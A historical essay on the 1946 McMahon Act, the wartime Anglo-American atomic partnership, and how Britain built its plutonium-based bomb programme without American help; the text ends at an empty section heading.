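# The McMahon Act of 1946 and the British and French atomic bombs

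## What had the United States, Britain, Canada and France shared by 1945?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, made it a crime under American law to pass information on atomic weapons to any other country. The ban covered Britain and Canada, which had been partners of the United States in the wartime bomb project, as well as the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, before the two American allies that went on to build one, Britain (1952) and France (1960). How much the secrecy hindered each country depends first on what it already knew when the war ended.

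### What a bomb programme needs

To build an atomic bomb, a state needs fissile material, a working weapon design, industrial plant, and people trained to run the plant and build the weapon. The fissile material is uranium-235 or plutonium. When a neutron strikes an atom of either, the atom can split, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split other atoms. Above a certain quantity, the critical mass, this chain reaction sustains itself.

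The main obstacle is obtaining the material. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and because it behaves chemically like the rest, a plant has to separate it using a very small difference in weight. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. A reactor (a "pile", in the language of the 1940s) makes it from ordinary uranium, and a chemical plant then extracts it from fuel so radioactive that the operators have to work behind thick concrete. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs, employed far more people to produce the material than to design the weapons. Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, puts the workforce at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, at close to 75,000 in the summer of 1945, and gives almost 51,000 for Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons, had several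 thousand people within a year of opening.

Trained people are easy to underrate because much of what they know is tacit knowledge, skill that comes from doing the work and that documents do not fully convey. Gowing (1974), in *Canada's Plutonium Contribution to Britain's Nuclear Weapons Programme*, a set of excerpts from her official history, gives an example from the later British project. Scientists at Harwell, the research establishment, had worked out how to purify plutonium and turn it into metal, and their process produced a delicate pink compound. When industrial workers at the Windscale factory first ran the process, the compound came out a dirty greenish-brown and the metal was too impure for a bomb. Missing skill was not the only cause, since Windscale also had no means of stirring. But Windscale had trouble reproducing the process even though the two sites belonged to one national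 programme and had no secrecy between them.

### How Britain lost its lead

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235, not the tons physicists had assumed. Their six-page memorandum turned the bomb from a curiosity into something a government might attempt. A British committee code-named MAUD reported in the summer of 1941 that a bomb was feasible, though very expensive. Churchill then approved a project under the cover name Tube Alloys. Lee calls him the first national leader to approve an atomic weapons programme.

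Britain was ahead of the United States in 1940 and 1941, and its scientists gave the Americans most of what they knew. Henry Tizard, a government science adviser, took a mission to Washington in the autumn of 1940 with orders to disclose everything Britain was doing in science. In August 1941 Mark Oliphant, a physicist on Britain's MAUD committee, found that the head of the American uranium committee had a "mild mania" for secrecy, and he personally made sure that its other members learned what MAUD had concluded. Roosevelt wrote to Churchill that October suggesting that the two countries coordinate their efforts or even run them jointly. Churchill took two months to send a cool, noncommittal reply.

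Lee considers that delay one of Churchill's graver errors, because Britain could still have joined as a near equal. In the master's thesis *Atoms, Pounds and Poor Relations*, Gustafson (2000) doubts that the delay mattered, because the Americans would have caught up on theory quickly, paid most of the production costs and demanded a matching share of the return. The spending figures support Gustafson's view. Tube Alloys was spending about £430,000 a year on research when the Manhattan Project was spending £8.75 million and had awarded construction contracts worth £100 million. An agreement in 1941 would not have closed that gap, but Britain might have obtained better terms for access to American plants while the Americans still needed British physics.

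By mid-1942 the United States largely no longer needed British help. John Anderson, the minister in charge of Tube Alloys, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was losing its value and that it should merge the projects while it still had something to contribute. In September General Leslie Groves of the US Army took over the Manhattan Project, and he wanted to restrict the flow of information between its parts. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) reproduces a letter from that December in which James Conant, one of the scientists who oversaw the project for Roosevelt, argued for cutting Britain off. Conant wrote that the only reason to share a military secret with an ally was to help win the current war, and that telling the British how to make fissile material would not help because they were not making any. He would therefore have denied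 them information about bomb design, reactors and plutonium. He also thought that secrets would be easier to keep in one country. American officials also suspected that Britain wanted a commercial advantage after the war.

Roosevelt agreed to the restriction that month. Britain retaliated by withholding its own information and scientists, and exchange stopped altogether. British officials estimated that an independent programme would need some 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and that a plant to produce a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium a day might cost £50 million. They saw little chance of a bomb before the war in Europe ended, and advised another approach to the Americans. The break also hurt the American project, because when British experts saw the designs for the uranium plant again in late 1943, the construction schedule left no room for the larger changes they proposed.

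### The Quebec Agreement and the Hyde Park aide-mémoire

Churchill persuaded Roosevelt in the summer of 1943, and the two men signed a secret agreement at Quebec on 19 August. Under the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), neither country would use the bomb against the other, use it against anyone else without the other's consent, or pass information about it to third parties unless both agreed. Britain gave up any claim to post-war industrial and commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair. A Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian, would oversee the work. Canada did not sign the agreement. A week earlier, Churchill had written to the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, to propose that Canada have a seat on the committee, citing the part it was already playing. The Churchill Archives Centre holds the letter.

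Three clauses on information mattered most for what followed. Members of the committee and their close technical advisers would exchange all information. In research and development there would be "full and effective interchange" between people "engaged in the same sections of the field". For the design, construction and operation of large plants, however, exchange would depend on ad hoc arrangements, section by section, according to what would finish the bomb soonest. A British scientist could therefore learn about research he was also doing, but had no right to learn how a factory worked. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, points out in a comment on Wellerstein's article that this wording was just what Groves needed to withhold engineering know-how. Conant had warned that the line between research and development was nebulous, since the same people often did both. The agreement drew a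 line there anyway, and in practice Groves decided where it ran.

*Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a later State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes completing the weapon for the war then in progress as the agreement's sole object. The promise about peacetime came a year later, in an aide-mémoire that Roosevelt and Churchill initialled at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. The document is dated 18 September 1944, though a marginal note corrects this to the 19th. They rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb with a view to international control. They agreed that full collaboration "for military and commercial purposes" should continue after the defeat of Japan until both governments decided to end it. In a third point, which appears in *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944), they called for enquiries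 into the activities of the Danish physicist Niels Bohr.

For Britain this was the most valuable promise of the partnership, but after Roosevelt died in April 1945 the responsible American officials had no authenticated text of it. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask London for a photographic copy. Churchill supplied it in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, remarking that a trusted officer had flown it out. Within two years the United States had abandoned the promise.

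### What the British saw, and what they did not

The British mission at Los Alamos never had more than about thirty scientists, but they were unusually good ones. James Chadwick, who led it at first, had discovered the neutron. By Lee's count almost a third of the long-term members headed research groups. Frisch ran experiments that fixed how much enriched uranium the uranium bomb required, and this spared the laboratory a full test of that weapon. Peierls led a group on implosion, the inward compression of the plutonium core by high explosive. William Penney, a specialist in blast waves, sat on the committee that drew up the list of Japanese targets. The official American history nonetheless rated Britain's technical and engineering contribution as "practically nil". Lee's own judgement lies between the two national versions: the United States would have built the bomb without the British,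 and the British did far more than their numbers would suggest. For the later history the flow of knowledge in the other direction counts for more. These thirty people went home having helped to design a working bomb. (One of them, Klaus Fuchs, was also passing what he knew to the Soviet Union.)

British access to the work on fissile material was uneven. Oliphant's team, which had 35 members at its largest, had complete access to electromagnetic separation, which sorts uranium atoms with magnets, both at the Berkeley laboratory and in the Oak Ridge plant. Other British experts reviewed the gaseous diffusion plant, in which uranium gas seeps through fine barriers, and a few stayed on in New York with the company that designed it. But Groves kept the British almost entirely out of the plutonium plant at Hanford, which Chadwick visited once, and even at Los Alamos they took no part in plutonium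 chemistry and metallurgy. Wellerstein says that they still learned a lot about plutonium there, presumably more about how it behaves in a weapon than about how to manufacture it. This gap was serious because Britain and France both made their first bombs with plutonium.

Skinner (2019), in *The Development of Nuclear Military Strategy and Anglo-American Relations, 1939–1958*, argues from the wartime record that the American and British governments never had a special partnership, only cooperation among scientists and over resources. The treatment of plutonium fits that reading well. So does the joint purchase of uranium ore, which the two governments organised through a Combined Development Trust from June 1944, since the Americans cooperated fully where they needed something.

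### The Montreal laboratory

The partners also worked together in Montreal, where a British-led team and its Canadian hosts were trying to build a heavy-water reactor. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, slows neutrons so effectively that unenriched uranium can sustain a chain reaction in it. Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski had worked on the idea in Paris and brought it to Britain in 1940, when they escaped with most of the world's supply of heavy water. Both later worked in Montreal, as did the physicist Pierre Auger and the chemists Jules Guéron and Bertrand Goldschmidt.

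Gowing describes the staff of the Montreal laboratory as bitter, divided and demoralised before John Cockcroft, a British physicist, took charge and repaired relations with the Canadians. The laboratory also depended on American goodwill, because the United States controlled the output of the continent's one large heavy-water plant, in British Columbia. Groves agreed in 1944 to supply the heavy water, on the condition that Montreal could have data from the American research reactors but nothing from the production reactors at Hanford and no information about plutonium.

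The Montreal chemists therefore worked out plutonium separation for themselves. Goldschmidt had a head start from working in Chicago in 1942 under Glenn Seaborg, the American chemist who was developing ways to separate plutonium from uranium. He was the only French citizen to work on the Manhattan Project in the United States. In Montreal he led the section seeking a separation process for the planned Canadian reactor. The Americans were using precipitation, which turns plutonium into a solid that drops out of solution. Goldschmidt's section chose solvent extraction, in which a second liquid draws the plutonium out, and which Gowing says held more promise for large plants. The allies thus learned to separate plutonium despite the American restriction, using a different method developed under a French citizen.

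His nationality worried Washington. American officials had never trusted the Free French, the exile movement under Charles de Gaulle. According to Gustafson, the British also favoured keeping French leaders uninformed after the liberation, even though French scientists had patent claims in the field. The official history from the US Army's Office of the Chief of Military History (1985) treats the French scientists' return home as a strain on the partnership. France was a third party under the Quebec Agreement, and its citizens in Montreal were carrying home information that neither signatory could release without the other's consent.

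### What each country knew when the war ended

In September 1945 only the United States had a complete atomic bomb program: two working designs, uranium separation plants, production reactors, and a workforce that had run them.

Britain knew how to design a bomb, and Penney, who would lead its weapons work, had learned this first-hand. Its scientists had inside knowledge of both main methods of enriching uranium, and Cockcroft's team had designed NRX, a large heavy-water reactor under construction at Chalk River in Ontario. But Britain lacked the factories it needed and had nobody who had run a plutonium plant. By Gowing's account, the engineer Christopher Hinton knew nothing about atomic energy when the government asked him at the end of 1945 to build the British plutonium factories.

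Canada had the Montreal team, uranium, and ZEEP, a small reactor at Chalk River that first sustained a chain reaction on 5 September 1945. It took no part in designing the weapon.

The French government had received nothing, but France had five scientists who between them understood heavy-water reactors and a promising way of extracting plutonium. None of them had worked at Los Alamos, so France would have to work out how to build the weapon from scratch. It also had no plant of any kind.

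## What did the McMahon Act forbid, and why did it cover allies?

President Harry Truman signed the McMahon Act on 1 August 1946, and it took effect on 1 January 1947. Most of the debate in Washington had been about who should run the American programme. The Act transferred it from the army to the Atomic Energy Commission, a body of five civilians. The commission took ownership of all fissile material in the country and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Section 10, headed "Control of Information", set secrecy rules that stood in the way of any further exchange with Britain and Canada.

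### The terms of section 10

Section 10 of the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) opens with two conflicting instructions to the commission. The first was to allow "no exchange of information with other nations" on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective and enforceable international safeguards against its destructive use existed. The second was to encourage the spread of scientific and technical information, because science depends on the free exchange of ideas and criticism.

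The first instruction applied only to industrial uses. The section dealt with weapons through criminal law, using a new category called restricted data, which meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the commission decided could be published without harming defence and security.

The penalties depended on intent. Anyone who passed restricted data to another person, or tried or conspired to, "with intent to secure an advantage to any foreign nation" faced up to twenty years in prison and a fine of up to $20,000. If the intent was to injure the United States, a jury could also recommend death or life imprisonment. Someone who had neither intention, but had reason to believe that the data would be used in either way, faced up to ten years and $10,000. The higher penalties also applied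 to anyone who acquired restricted data, or stole or destroyed records of it, with either intent. Only the Attorney General could order a prosecution.

The Act covered allies because it referred to "any foreign nation". Suppose that an American engineer had given William Penney the drawings of a Hanford reactor because he thought Britain deserved them. He could have gone to prison for twenty years for intending to help a foreign nation. A court could not have sentenced him to death, because he meant no harm to the United States. The death penalty was the only part of that section of the Act where it could matter whether someone had helped an ally or an enemy.

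Other sections banned help that involved no secrets. Section 5 made it a crime to export fissile material, or to take part "directly or indirectly" in producing it outside the United States. An American company that helped build a British plutonium factory would have broken the law even if its engineers had disclosed nothing. The commission could not supply fissile material to a foreign government or license one to use it.

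### Why information was secret from the start

Section 10 restricted everything on the listed subjects until the commission released it, so no official ever had to classify anything. Under the usual American practice, an official decides that a document is sensitive and stamps it, and the Espionage Act then protects it. Under Section 10, if a physicist worked out a new way to compress plutonium, his notes were restricted data as soon as he wrote them. On the wording of the Act, this held even if he had never worked for the government. The rule is usually called "born secret" or "born classified". The historian Richard Hewlett used the second term in the title of a paper that the House Committee on Government Operations later reprinted.

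Wellerstein (2013), in *Liminal 1946*, an article on that year's atomic politics, explains to a reader how Congress arrived at the Act's odd secrecy rule. The drafters wanted the commission to enforce secrecy but not to have the power to make things secret. After several awkward attempts, they defined the scope of secrecy in the statute itself and left the commission with only the power to release information. They did not think about private inventors, because the Act gave the commission a monopoly over most of the technology. Wellerstein does not dispute that this was "monstrously bad reasoning", and he thinks the result is probably unconstitutional.

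*Security Classification of Information*, a reference work on American secrecy rules, describes the Act as continuing the Manhattan Project's comprehensive and rigid controls. During the war, however, Groves and the Combined Policy Committee could decide, case by case, to show British scientists information that they kept from everyone else. The Act's new exception covered only data that was safe to publish, which the Soviet Union could read too. The commission had no explicit power to share information with an ally in confidence until the U.S. Congress created a limited one in *Public Law 235* (1951). Before then, the only flexibility came from the Act's wording on intent, which allowed an official to argue that a particular exchange was for America's own advantage.

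### From McMahon's draft to the final vote

The first atomic energy bill, the May-Johnson bill, reached Congress in October 1945. War Department lawyers had drafted it with help from Conant and from Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science. It would have let a new commission write its own secrecy guidelines, much as the army and navy did, with up to ten years in prison for breaches. Many Manhattan Project scientists disliked the secrecy and feared that military officers would dominate the commission. They lobbied effectively, and by the end of the year Truman had withdrawn his support.

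McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, introduced his alternative on 20 December. According to Wellerstein, it looked like something the scientists would have written and originally had no secrecy provisions. The section that became "Control of Information" was then titled "Dissemination of Information".

Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 and exposed a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The public learned of it in February 1946, when Groves leaked the story to the press during congressional hearings on McMahon's bill. Canada arrested 22 people. Wellerstein says that Groves was not very worried, because he had kept the Canadians away from everything he considered important, but that the leak served his purpose of discrediting the campaign against secrecy. McMahon called a closed session of his committee, at which Groves told the senators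 that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked at the Montreal laboratory, had given Soviet agents information about the Manhattan Project. A London court sentenced Nunn May to ten years in prison in May 1946.

In April the committee rewrote the bill. It added the restricted data clause and gave the armed forces a Military Liaison Committee with the right to advise the commission and appeal its decisions. The scientists put up little resistance. Their movement had lost momentum, and by then they mostly wanted a law that kept the army from running everything.

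The Senate passed the bill unopposed on 1 June by a voice vote. In the House of Representatives, most of the critics thought it too lax. Helen Gahagan Douglas, the California congresswoman who sponsored it there, had to answer the charge that it would give away the secret of the bomb. She argued that the American lead in weapons could only be temporary, but that openness could preserve the lead in research. The House passed its version by 265 votes to 79 on 20 July, after adding the death penalty and requiring the FBI to investigate everyone with access to restricted data. The two chambers' compromise of 26 July kept both additions. McMahon defended the contradiction between the law's provisions for openness and those for secrecy by arguing that looking for a policy between them would produce rational discussion.

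Wellerstein considers the final law much worse on secrecy than the May-Johnson bill that the scientists had defeated. It was probably worse for Britain as well, because the commission proposed in May-Johnson would have written its own rules and might have written one for wartime partners.

### Attlee's request and Truman's refusal

While Congress was working on the bill, Britain was negotiating separately with the Truman administration. Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill as prime minister in July 1945, came to Washington in November with Mackenzie King. On 15 November Truman, Attlee and King declared that they would ask the United Nations to set up a commission on atomic energy. They also said they would keep industrial information to themselves for the time being, because the military use of atomic energy depends largely on the same methods and processes as industrial use (Truman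 Library, 1945). They were not convinced that spreading such information would help before there were "effective, reciprocal, and enforceable safeguards acceptable to all nations". Section 10 later used nearly the same condition, so Congress applied to Britain a principle that Attlee had already signed.

Attlee saw no conflict, because he thought the declaration concerned what the three partners would tell the rest of the world. The next day he, Truman and King signed a short memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" among the three countries, in which they asked the Combined Policy Committee to recommend how to arrange it. The committee's minutes show that in December it appointed Groves, the British diplomat Roger Makins and a Canadian to draft a replacement for the Quebec Agreement. The replacement was to be an executive agreement, which a president can conclude without a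 vote in Congress.

By Arneson's account, the American draft provided for full cooperation in exchanging the information each country needed for its own programme. But the American members then raised Article 102 of the UN Charter, which requires members to register their international agreements with the United Nations. A new atomic pact would have to become public just as the three governments were asking the world to accept international control. Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and the Americans began to doubt whether they should help put such plants in a country so exposed to attack in a future war. The British offered to record the terms in the committee's minutes instead of making a new agreement. The Americans, with Canadian support, replied that this would still change the Quebec Agreement and so would still need registering, and the committee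 gave up on 15 April 1946.

Attlee appealed to Truman the next day, arguing that full cooperation required at least a full exchange of information and a fair division of material. Truman quotes his reply of 20 April in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, a newspaper instalment of his memoirs. He wrote that the Quebec Agreement had not obliged the United States to give Britain plant designs after the war, and that he would not have signed the November memorandum if anyone had told him it was meant to impose such an obligation. He thought it would be "exceedingly unwise" from the standpoint of both countries for the United States to agree at that moment to help Britain build an atomic energy plant. He did not want people to say that the three governments had called for international control one day and agreed the next to equip Britain with its own factories.

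Attlee took until 7 June to answer, partly because he wanted to consult Mackenzie King. In a long cable that went back to 1940, he wrote that British scientists had been among the first to explore the bomb. Britain had agreed to help the American project in the belief that it would have free access to the knowledge gained there, and so could concentrate on radar and jet engines. He pointed out that the two countries were still pooling their uranium and asked why they should stop pooling information. He also rejected the argument based on the United Nations, saying that the three governments' special relationship in this field was a matter of public record and that they could continue their wartime cooperation until a wider system replaced it. Truman did not reply at once. He explains that he could make no statement of policy until Congress had acted, and it was already clear that any bill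 it passed would seriously restrict cooperation with Britain.

Canada stayed out of the quarrel. Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, reports that Attlee had urged King to take a strong position on what "full and effective cooperation" meant and that King had declined. The Canadian embassy sent a letter stating that Canada had always given the Americans full information about its own work and that an American official was permanently stationed at Chalk River. The letter did not interpret the phrase.

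### Why the Act made no exception for allies

The spy cases are the best explanation for the secrecy clause. Wellerstein credits the Gouzenko affair with changing the minds of McMahon and his colleagues, and the dates fit, since the story broke in February and the clause appeared in April. The cases also gave senators a reason to distrust allies, because the spy whom Groves named to them was a British scientist who had worked in Canada. They do less to explain why the administration refused Attlee, since Arneson's account of those talks gives other reasons and does not mention spies.

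The bar on industrial exchange was conditional because of hopes for the United Nations. Washington could not easily build a private atomic alliance while trying to persuade the Soviet Union to accept international control. In a letter to McMahon of 2 February, Truman (1946) asked for a commission that could immediately carry out any international agreement on sharing information, so he evidently expected the restrictions to change. But in September Bernard Baruch, the chief American negotiator at the United Nations, told him there was no sign of an agreement. Less than two months after Truman signed the Act, Congress was unlikely ever to lift the bar.

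Some Americans also believed that they could keep the bomb to themselves for a long time. Control of uranium encouraged this belief. In December 1945 Groves told the Combined Policy Committee that there was no evidence of high-grade deposits in the Soviet Union, and the committee reaffirmed its policy of trying to buy up every deposit it could. A wish to preserve the monopoly would explain secrecy towards Moscow, but the British members of the committee supported the same uranium policy, so it explains secrecy towards London only on the further assumption that a second set of plants would be easier to spy on or capture. Not everyone in Congress expected the monopoly to endure, and Douglas had said openly that the lead would not last.

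Groves was involved in nearly all of this. He leaked the Gouzenko story, testified in the closed session and sat on the subcommittee that drafted the new agreement with Britain. He was the sole author of eight of the thirty documents that the U.S. State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy* lists for the first half of 1946. But he had failed to get the May-Johnson bill he wanted, so he could not simply dictate to Congress. The leak worked because many members already thought McMahon's bill too weak.

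The remaining explanation is that Congress did not know about the wartime agreements. Roosevelt had never shown the Quebec Agreement to the Senate, and in 1952 McMahon told Churchill that there would have been no McMahon Act if the senators had seen it. His claim may be unreliable, since he made it six years after the Act to one of the men who had signed the agreement. Events in 1947 also count against it. That November, the administration fully consulted the congressional committee on atomic energy before reopening talks with Britain. Arneson lists the aims as tidying up the wartime agreements and obtaining more of the uranium that Britain held, but not restoring British access to information. Congress might have added an exception in 1946 if it had known about the agreements, but the committee did not press for one when it discussed them in 1947.

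Congress probably never made a separate decision to exclude Britain. The spy scare prompted senators to write a clause against foreigners in general. The officials who knew Britain had a claim to different treatment were refusing that claim, so they had no reason to ask for an exception.

### Did the United States break its promises?

In June 1947 the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told the American ambassador, Douglas, that people in London felt the United States had not kept to the arrangements made at Quebec and Hyde Park. Douglas reported replying that the express terms of the legislation bound his government (Douglas, 1947, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*).

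The British case under the Quebec Agreement was weak, and Truman's reading of the agreement was more natural than Attlee's. The agreement's clause on large plants tied the exchange of information to finishing the bomb, and by 1946 the bomb was finished. Attlee argued correctly that the agreement did not rule out such exchanges, but he needed it to require them.

The Hyde Park aide-mémoire is much harder to reconcile with the American position. It promised full collaboration until both governments agreed to end it, and Britain had not agreed when Truman turned Attlee down in April 1946. Truman does not address the aide-mémoire in the passages he quotes from his April letter.

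The November memorandum lies somewhere between the two. "Full and effective cooperation" is vague, and Truman may well not have had factories in mind when he signed it. But he later claimed that the phrase covered only basic science, although the American draft of the following months had gone well beyond that. Attlee also said the British had made clear in the talks that their programme would include large plants.

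The ambassador was right under American law. A president's secret agreement cannot stop Congress from legislating, and Section 8 of the Act recognised only treaties approved by the Senate and international agreements that Congress approved after the Act. The wartime papers were neither. The British had accepted that weakness in December 1945, when their ambassador, Lord Halifax, sat on the committee that chose to make the replacement an executive agreement.

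Truman turned Attlee down in April 1946, citing reasons of policy, more than three months before he signed the Act and more than eight before it took effect, so the law does not explain the refusal. Even under Section 8, the administration could have honoured the Hyde Park promise by putting a new agreement to Congress, but it did not. The United States had never explicitly promised Britain the designs of its factories, but it had promised to go on collaborating, and the administration stopped doing so before Congress made such collaboration a crime.

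### How the cut-off worked

Attlee complained in his June cable that American officials had told the British, as soon as the war ended, that information would stop until the governments made new arrangements. The governments made none until January 1948, so the sharing had largely stopped by the time the Act became law. From January 1947, an American official who restarted it risked prison.

Some cooperation continued. Canada kept telling the Americans about its work at Chalk River, and Britain and the United States kept buying uranium together. In July 1946 the two countries agreed to divide new ore equally for the time being. Britain had no plants in which to use its half, so its ore piled up while the American programme ran short, which later gave the British something to bargain with.

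Britain could also read whatever the Americans published. In March 1946, an office under Groves began reviewing wartime documents for release, and the new commission took over its procedures that November. These procedures gave allies no special access, and much of what a plant engineer needed remained secret.

The scientists left Los Alamos gradually. The Act did not force them out immediately, because it let people whom the Manhattan Project had already cleared keep their access while the FBI investigated them. Ernest Titterton, a physicist who had stayed on to work on electronics, was the last member of the British mission to leave, in April 1947.

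## How did Britain build a bomb without American help?

British ministers began paying for a bomb before they formally decided to build one. On 10 August 1945, four days after Hiroshima, Attlee set up a secret cabinet committee, Gen 75, to look into a weapons programme. That December it approved a reactor and a chemical plant that together could make enough plutonium for fifteen bombs a year, at a cost of about £20 million. In January 1947, after Truman had refused Attlee's request for help and the McMahon Act had taken effect, ministers decided to make the bombs themselves.

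### Why ministers wanted a bomb

The chiefs of staff recommended in July 1946 that Britain acquire atomic weapons. On 9 August, eight days after Truman signed the Act, the head of the Royal Air Force formally asked for an atomic bomb. The chiefs thought Britain would need 200 bombs by 1957.

In October Gen 75 considered a second source of fissile material, a gaseous diffusion plant that would cost between £30 million and £40 million. Michael Perrin, an official who attended, remembered that the ministers were about to reject it as too expensive when Bevin, the foreign secretary, arrived late. Bevin complained about the way James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, had just talked to him, and said he did not want any other foreign secretary to be talked to like that. He said Britain had to have "this thing over here, whatever it costs", with "the bloody Union Jack flying on top of it".

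Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* places this outburst at the meeting of 8 January 1947 instead. Perrin's date is more convincing because he was in the room and linked the remark to an argument about money. That argument was less likely in January because, as Brown notes, the main economic ministers were not invited.

Another ad hoc committee, Gen 163, held the January meeting. It considered a proposal from Lord Portal, the wartime head of the RAF, who now ran the production of fissile material. The ministers agreed to develop atomic bombs and to put Penney in charge, although nobody told him until May. Bevin argued that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly".

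In his 1961 memoirs, Attlee defended the decision by arguing that he could not take risks with British security when NATO did not yet exist and the United States might withdraw into isolation, as it had after the First World War. Gowing, the official historian, thought the decision "emerged" from general assumptions rather than in response to an immediate military threat. She calls the feeling behind it "almost instinctive", a sense that a great power must have every major new weapon and that Britain, short of men, depended on its science. Penney similarly wrote in 1951 that making a bomb was "the discriminative test for a first-class power".

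Gowing's account fits the order of events better than Attlee's. Ministers approved the plutonium plant more than seven months before the Act became law, when they still expected American cooperation. The Act strengthened the case for a British bomb, but the wish for one existed before the Act.

The government told Parliament about the bomb project in May 1948, in an indirect answer to a question it had arranged in advance. An official notice barred the press from printing anything about the design, construction or location of atomic weapons. Inside the government, the project's cover name was High Explosive Research.

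### Choosing plutonium

High Explosive Research was a civilian project under the Ministry of Supply. Cockcroft ran the research establishment at Harwell, on a former airfield near Oxford. Hinton designed and built the factories from an office at Risley in Lancashire, and Penney's weapons team worked at Fort Halstead in Kent.

The scientists disagreed at first about which fissile material to make. Those who had stayed in Britain during the war preferred uranium-235, because British research on gaseous diffusion was well advanced. Those who had worked at Los Alamos wanted plutonium. They estimated that a uranium bomb would need ten times as much material to produce half the explosive force. A reactor would also cost about half as much as a diffusion plant. The government could not afford both at once, so it began with plutonium.

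Britain chose plutonium for its bomb, although it knew less about producing plutonium than uranium-235. Groves had kept British scientists almost entirely out of Hanford, and most of what the British knew about making plutonium came from Montreal.

### Reactors at Harwell and uranium from Springfields

Harwell started Britain's first reactor, a 100-kilowatt research machine called GLEEP, in August 1947. A larger 6,000-kilowatt reactor, BEPO, followed in July 1948. British staff at the Montreal laboratory had designed BEPO in 1945 and 1946, so the project inherited an almost complete design from the wartime partnership. Like an earlier American reactor at Oak Ridge, BEPO used graphite blocks to slow the neutrons and air to cool the reactor. Britain had no heavy water or enriched uranium, so graphite and natural uranium were the only practical combination. Hinton's engineers built BEPO and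 learned much that they later used on the bigger reactors at Windscale.

BEPO alone needed 40 tons of uranium metal. The chemical company ICI had started work on a small plant during the war, and by 1947 it was producing 3,000 pounds a week. But the plant needed refined uranium oxide, which the Act prohibited America from exporting. Britain had received 1,350 tons of ore by the end of 1946 under its agreement with the Americans, but it had no factory that could process the ore all the way into finished fuel.

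Hinton built a uranium metal plant at Springfields, near Preston, on the site of a former poison gas works. Workers there dissolved the ore in acid, purified the uranium with ether, turned it into a fluoride and heated that with calcium to obtain the metal. They cast the metal, pressed it into rods and sealed the rods in aluminium cans. The factory cost £5.5 million and produced its first metal in October 1948. The export ban made the need urgent, although a country planning to run large reactors would probably have wanted such a plant anyway.

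### The Windscale piles

The designers of the plutonium reactors at first assumed they would cool them with water, as the Americans did at Hanford. Such a pile would need about 30 million gallons of very pure water a day. It would also be dangerous if the supply failed, because water absorbs neutrons as well as heat, and losing it would speed up the chain reaction just as the cooling stopped. Groves told the British in 1946 that he would not be surprised to hear any morning that one of his piles "had gone up". The Americans kept theirs at least fifty miles from any town of more than 50,000 people, and their rules on distance would have excluded all of England and Wales. Hinton's office considered Arisaig, in the Scottish Highlands, where building would have been slow and skilled workers scarce.

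After the war the Americans let Portal visit Hanford, but he was not a scientist and brought back little of use. Hinton's own engineers proposed adding fins to the aluminium fuel cans, which would give the air a larger surface to cool, and feeding the air in at the centre of the pile so that it flowed outwards. Tests at Harwell showed that with these changes air at ordinary pressure could cool a small plutonium reactor. Hinton estimated that using air instead of water would cut the cost by 40 per cent and save time.

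Helium had been the first choice of gas, but the United States was the main source and, under the Act, would not supply it for making nuclear weapons. This restriction on materials would have applied even if the British had known everything about Hanford.

Hinton dropped the water-cooled design in April 1947, and construction began that September at Sellafield, on the coast of Cumberland. The government renamed the site Windscale so that nobody would confuse it with Springfields. The first pile started up in October 1950 and the second in June 1951, each with a chimney about 400 feet tall.

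Neither pile made as much plutonium as planned. The designers had miscalculated, and too much metal in the core was absorbing neutrons needed to sustain the reaction. According to Lowry's (2017) account of Tom Tuohy, a Windscale manager, Tuohy's superiors decided to trim metal from the fins of the fuel cans. The schedule left no time to send the cans back to the workshop at Springfields, so they had to be trimmed at Windscale. The designers might have found the error earlier with Hanford's operating records, though Hanford's piles had a different cooling system.

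### Separating the plutonium

Less than half of one per cent of the uranium in a can turned into plutonium. The cans were kept under water for 150 days to let the shortest-lived radioactivity die away, then went to a chemical plant to have the plutonium separated out.

The British separated plutonium from uranium by solvent extraction, a process developed in Montreal. The American method, precipitation, left the uranium in a form that was hard to recover, and solvent extraction avoided this problem. The Montreal team had tried their process on a Hanford fuel rod, which yielded just 20 milligrams of plutonium, and Hinton had to design a factory from that work. After 1946 his only source of plutonium for further tests was Canada's NRX reactor, whose fuel rods did not reach Britain until mid-1948. Harwell did not have a full laboratory for highly radioactive material until 1949. In the meantime,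 a pilot plant at Chalk River tested the process.

The plant at Windscale was ready on schedule in April 1951, took in its first radioactive material in February 1952 and exceeded its production targets for twelve years. It was the most successful part of the programme, and its method was better than the one the Americans had withheld.

Turning the plutonium into metal was harder. Windscale cast its first piece at the end of March 1952, but it was too impure for a bomb. Harwell and Windscale both had to do more work on the process, and they had little wartime experience of plutonium metallurgy to draw on.

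Wartime experience did not guarantee success either. British scientists had helped pioneer gaseous diffusion, and a British firm had supplied the nickel powder for the American plant. But the engineers who built Britain's own £14 million diffusion plant, at Capenhurst in Cheshire, chose an untried way of making the uranium gas. It did not work properly, and redesigning that part of the plant cost £250,000. Capenhurst began operating in 1953 but did not produce highly enriched uranium until 1954, too late for the first bomb.

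### Penney's bomb

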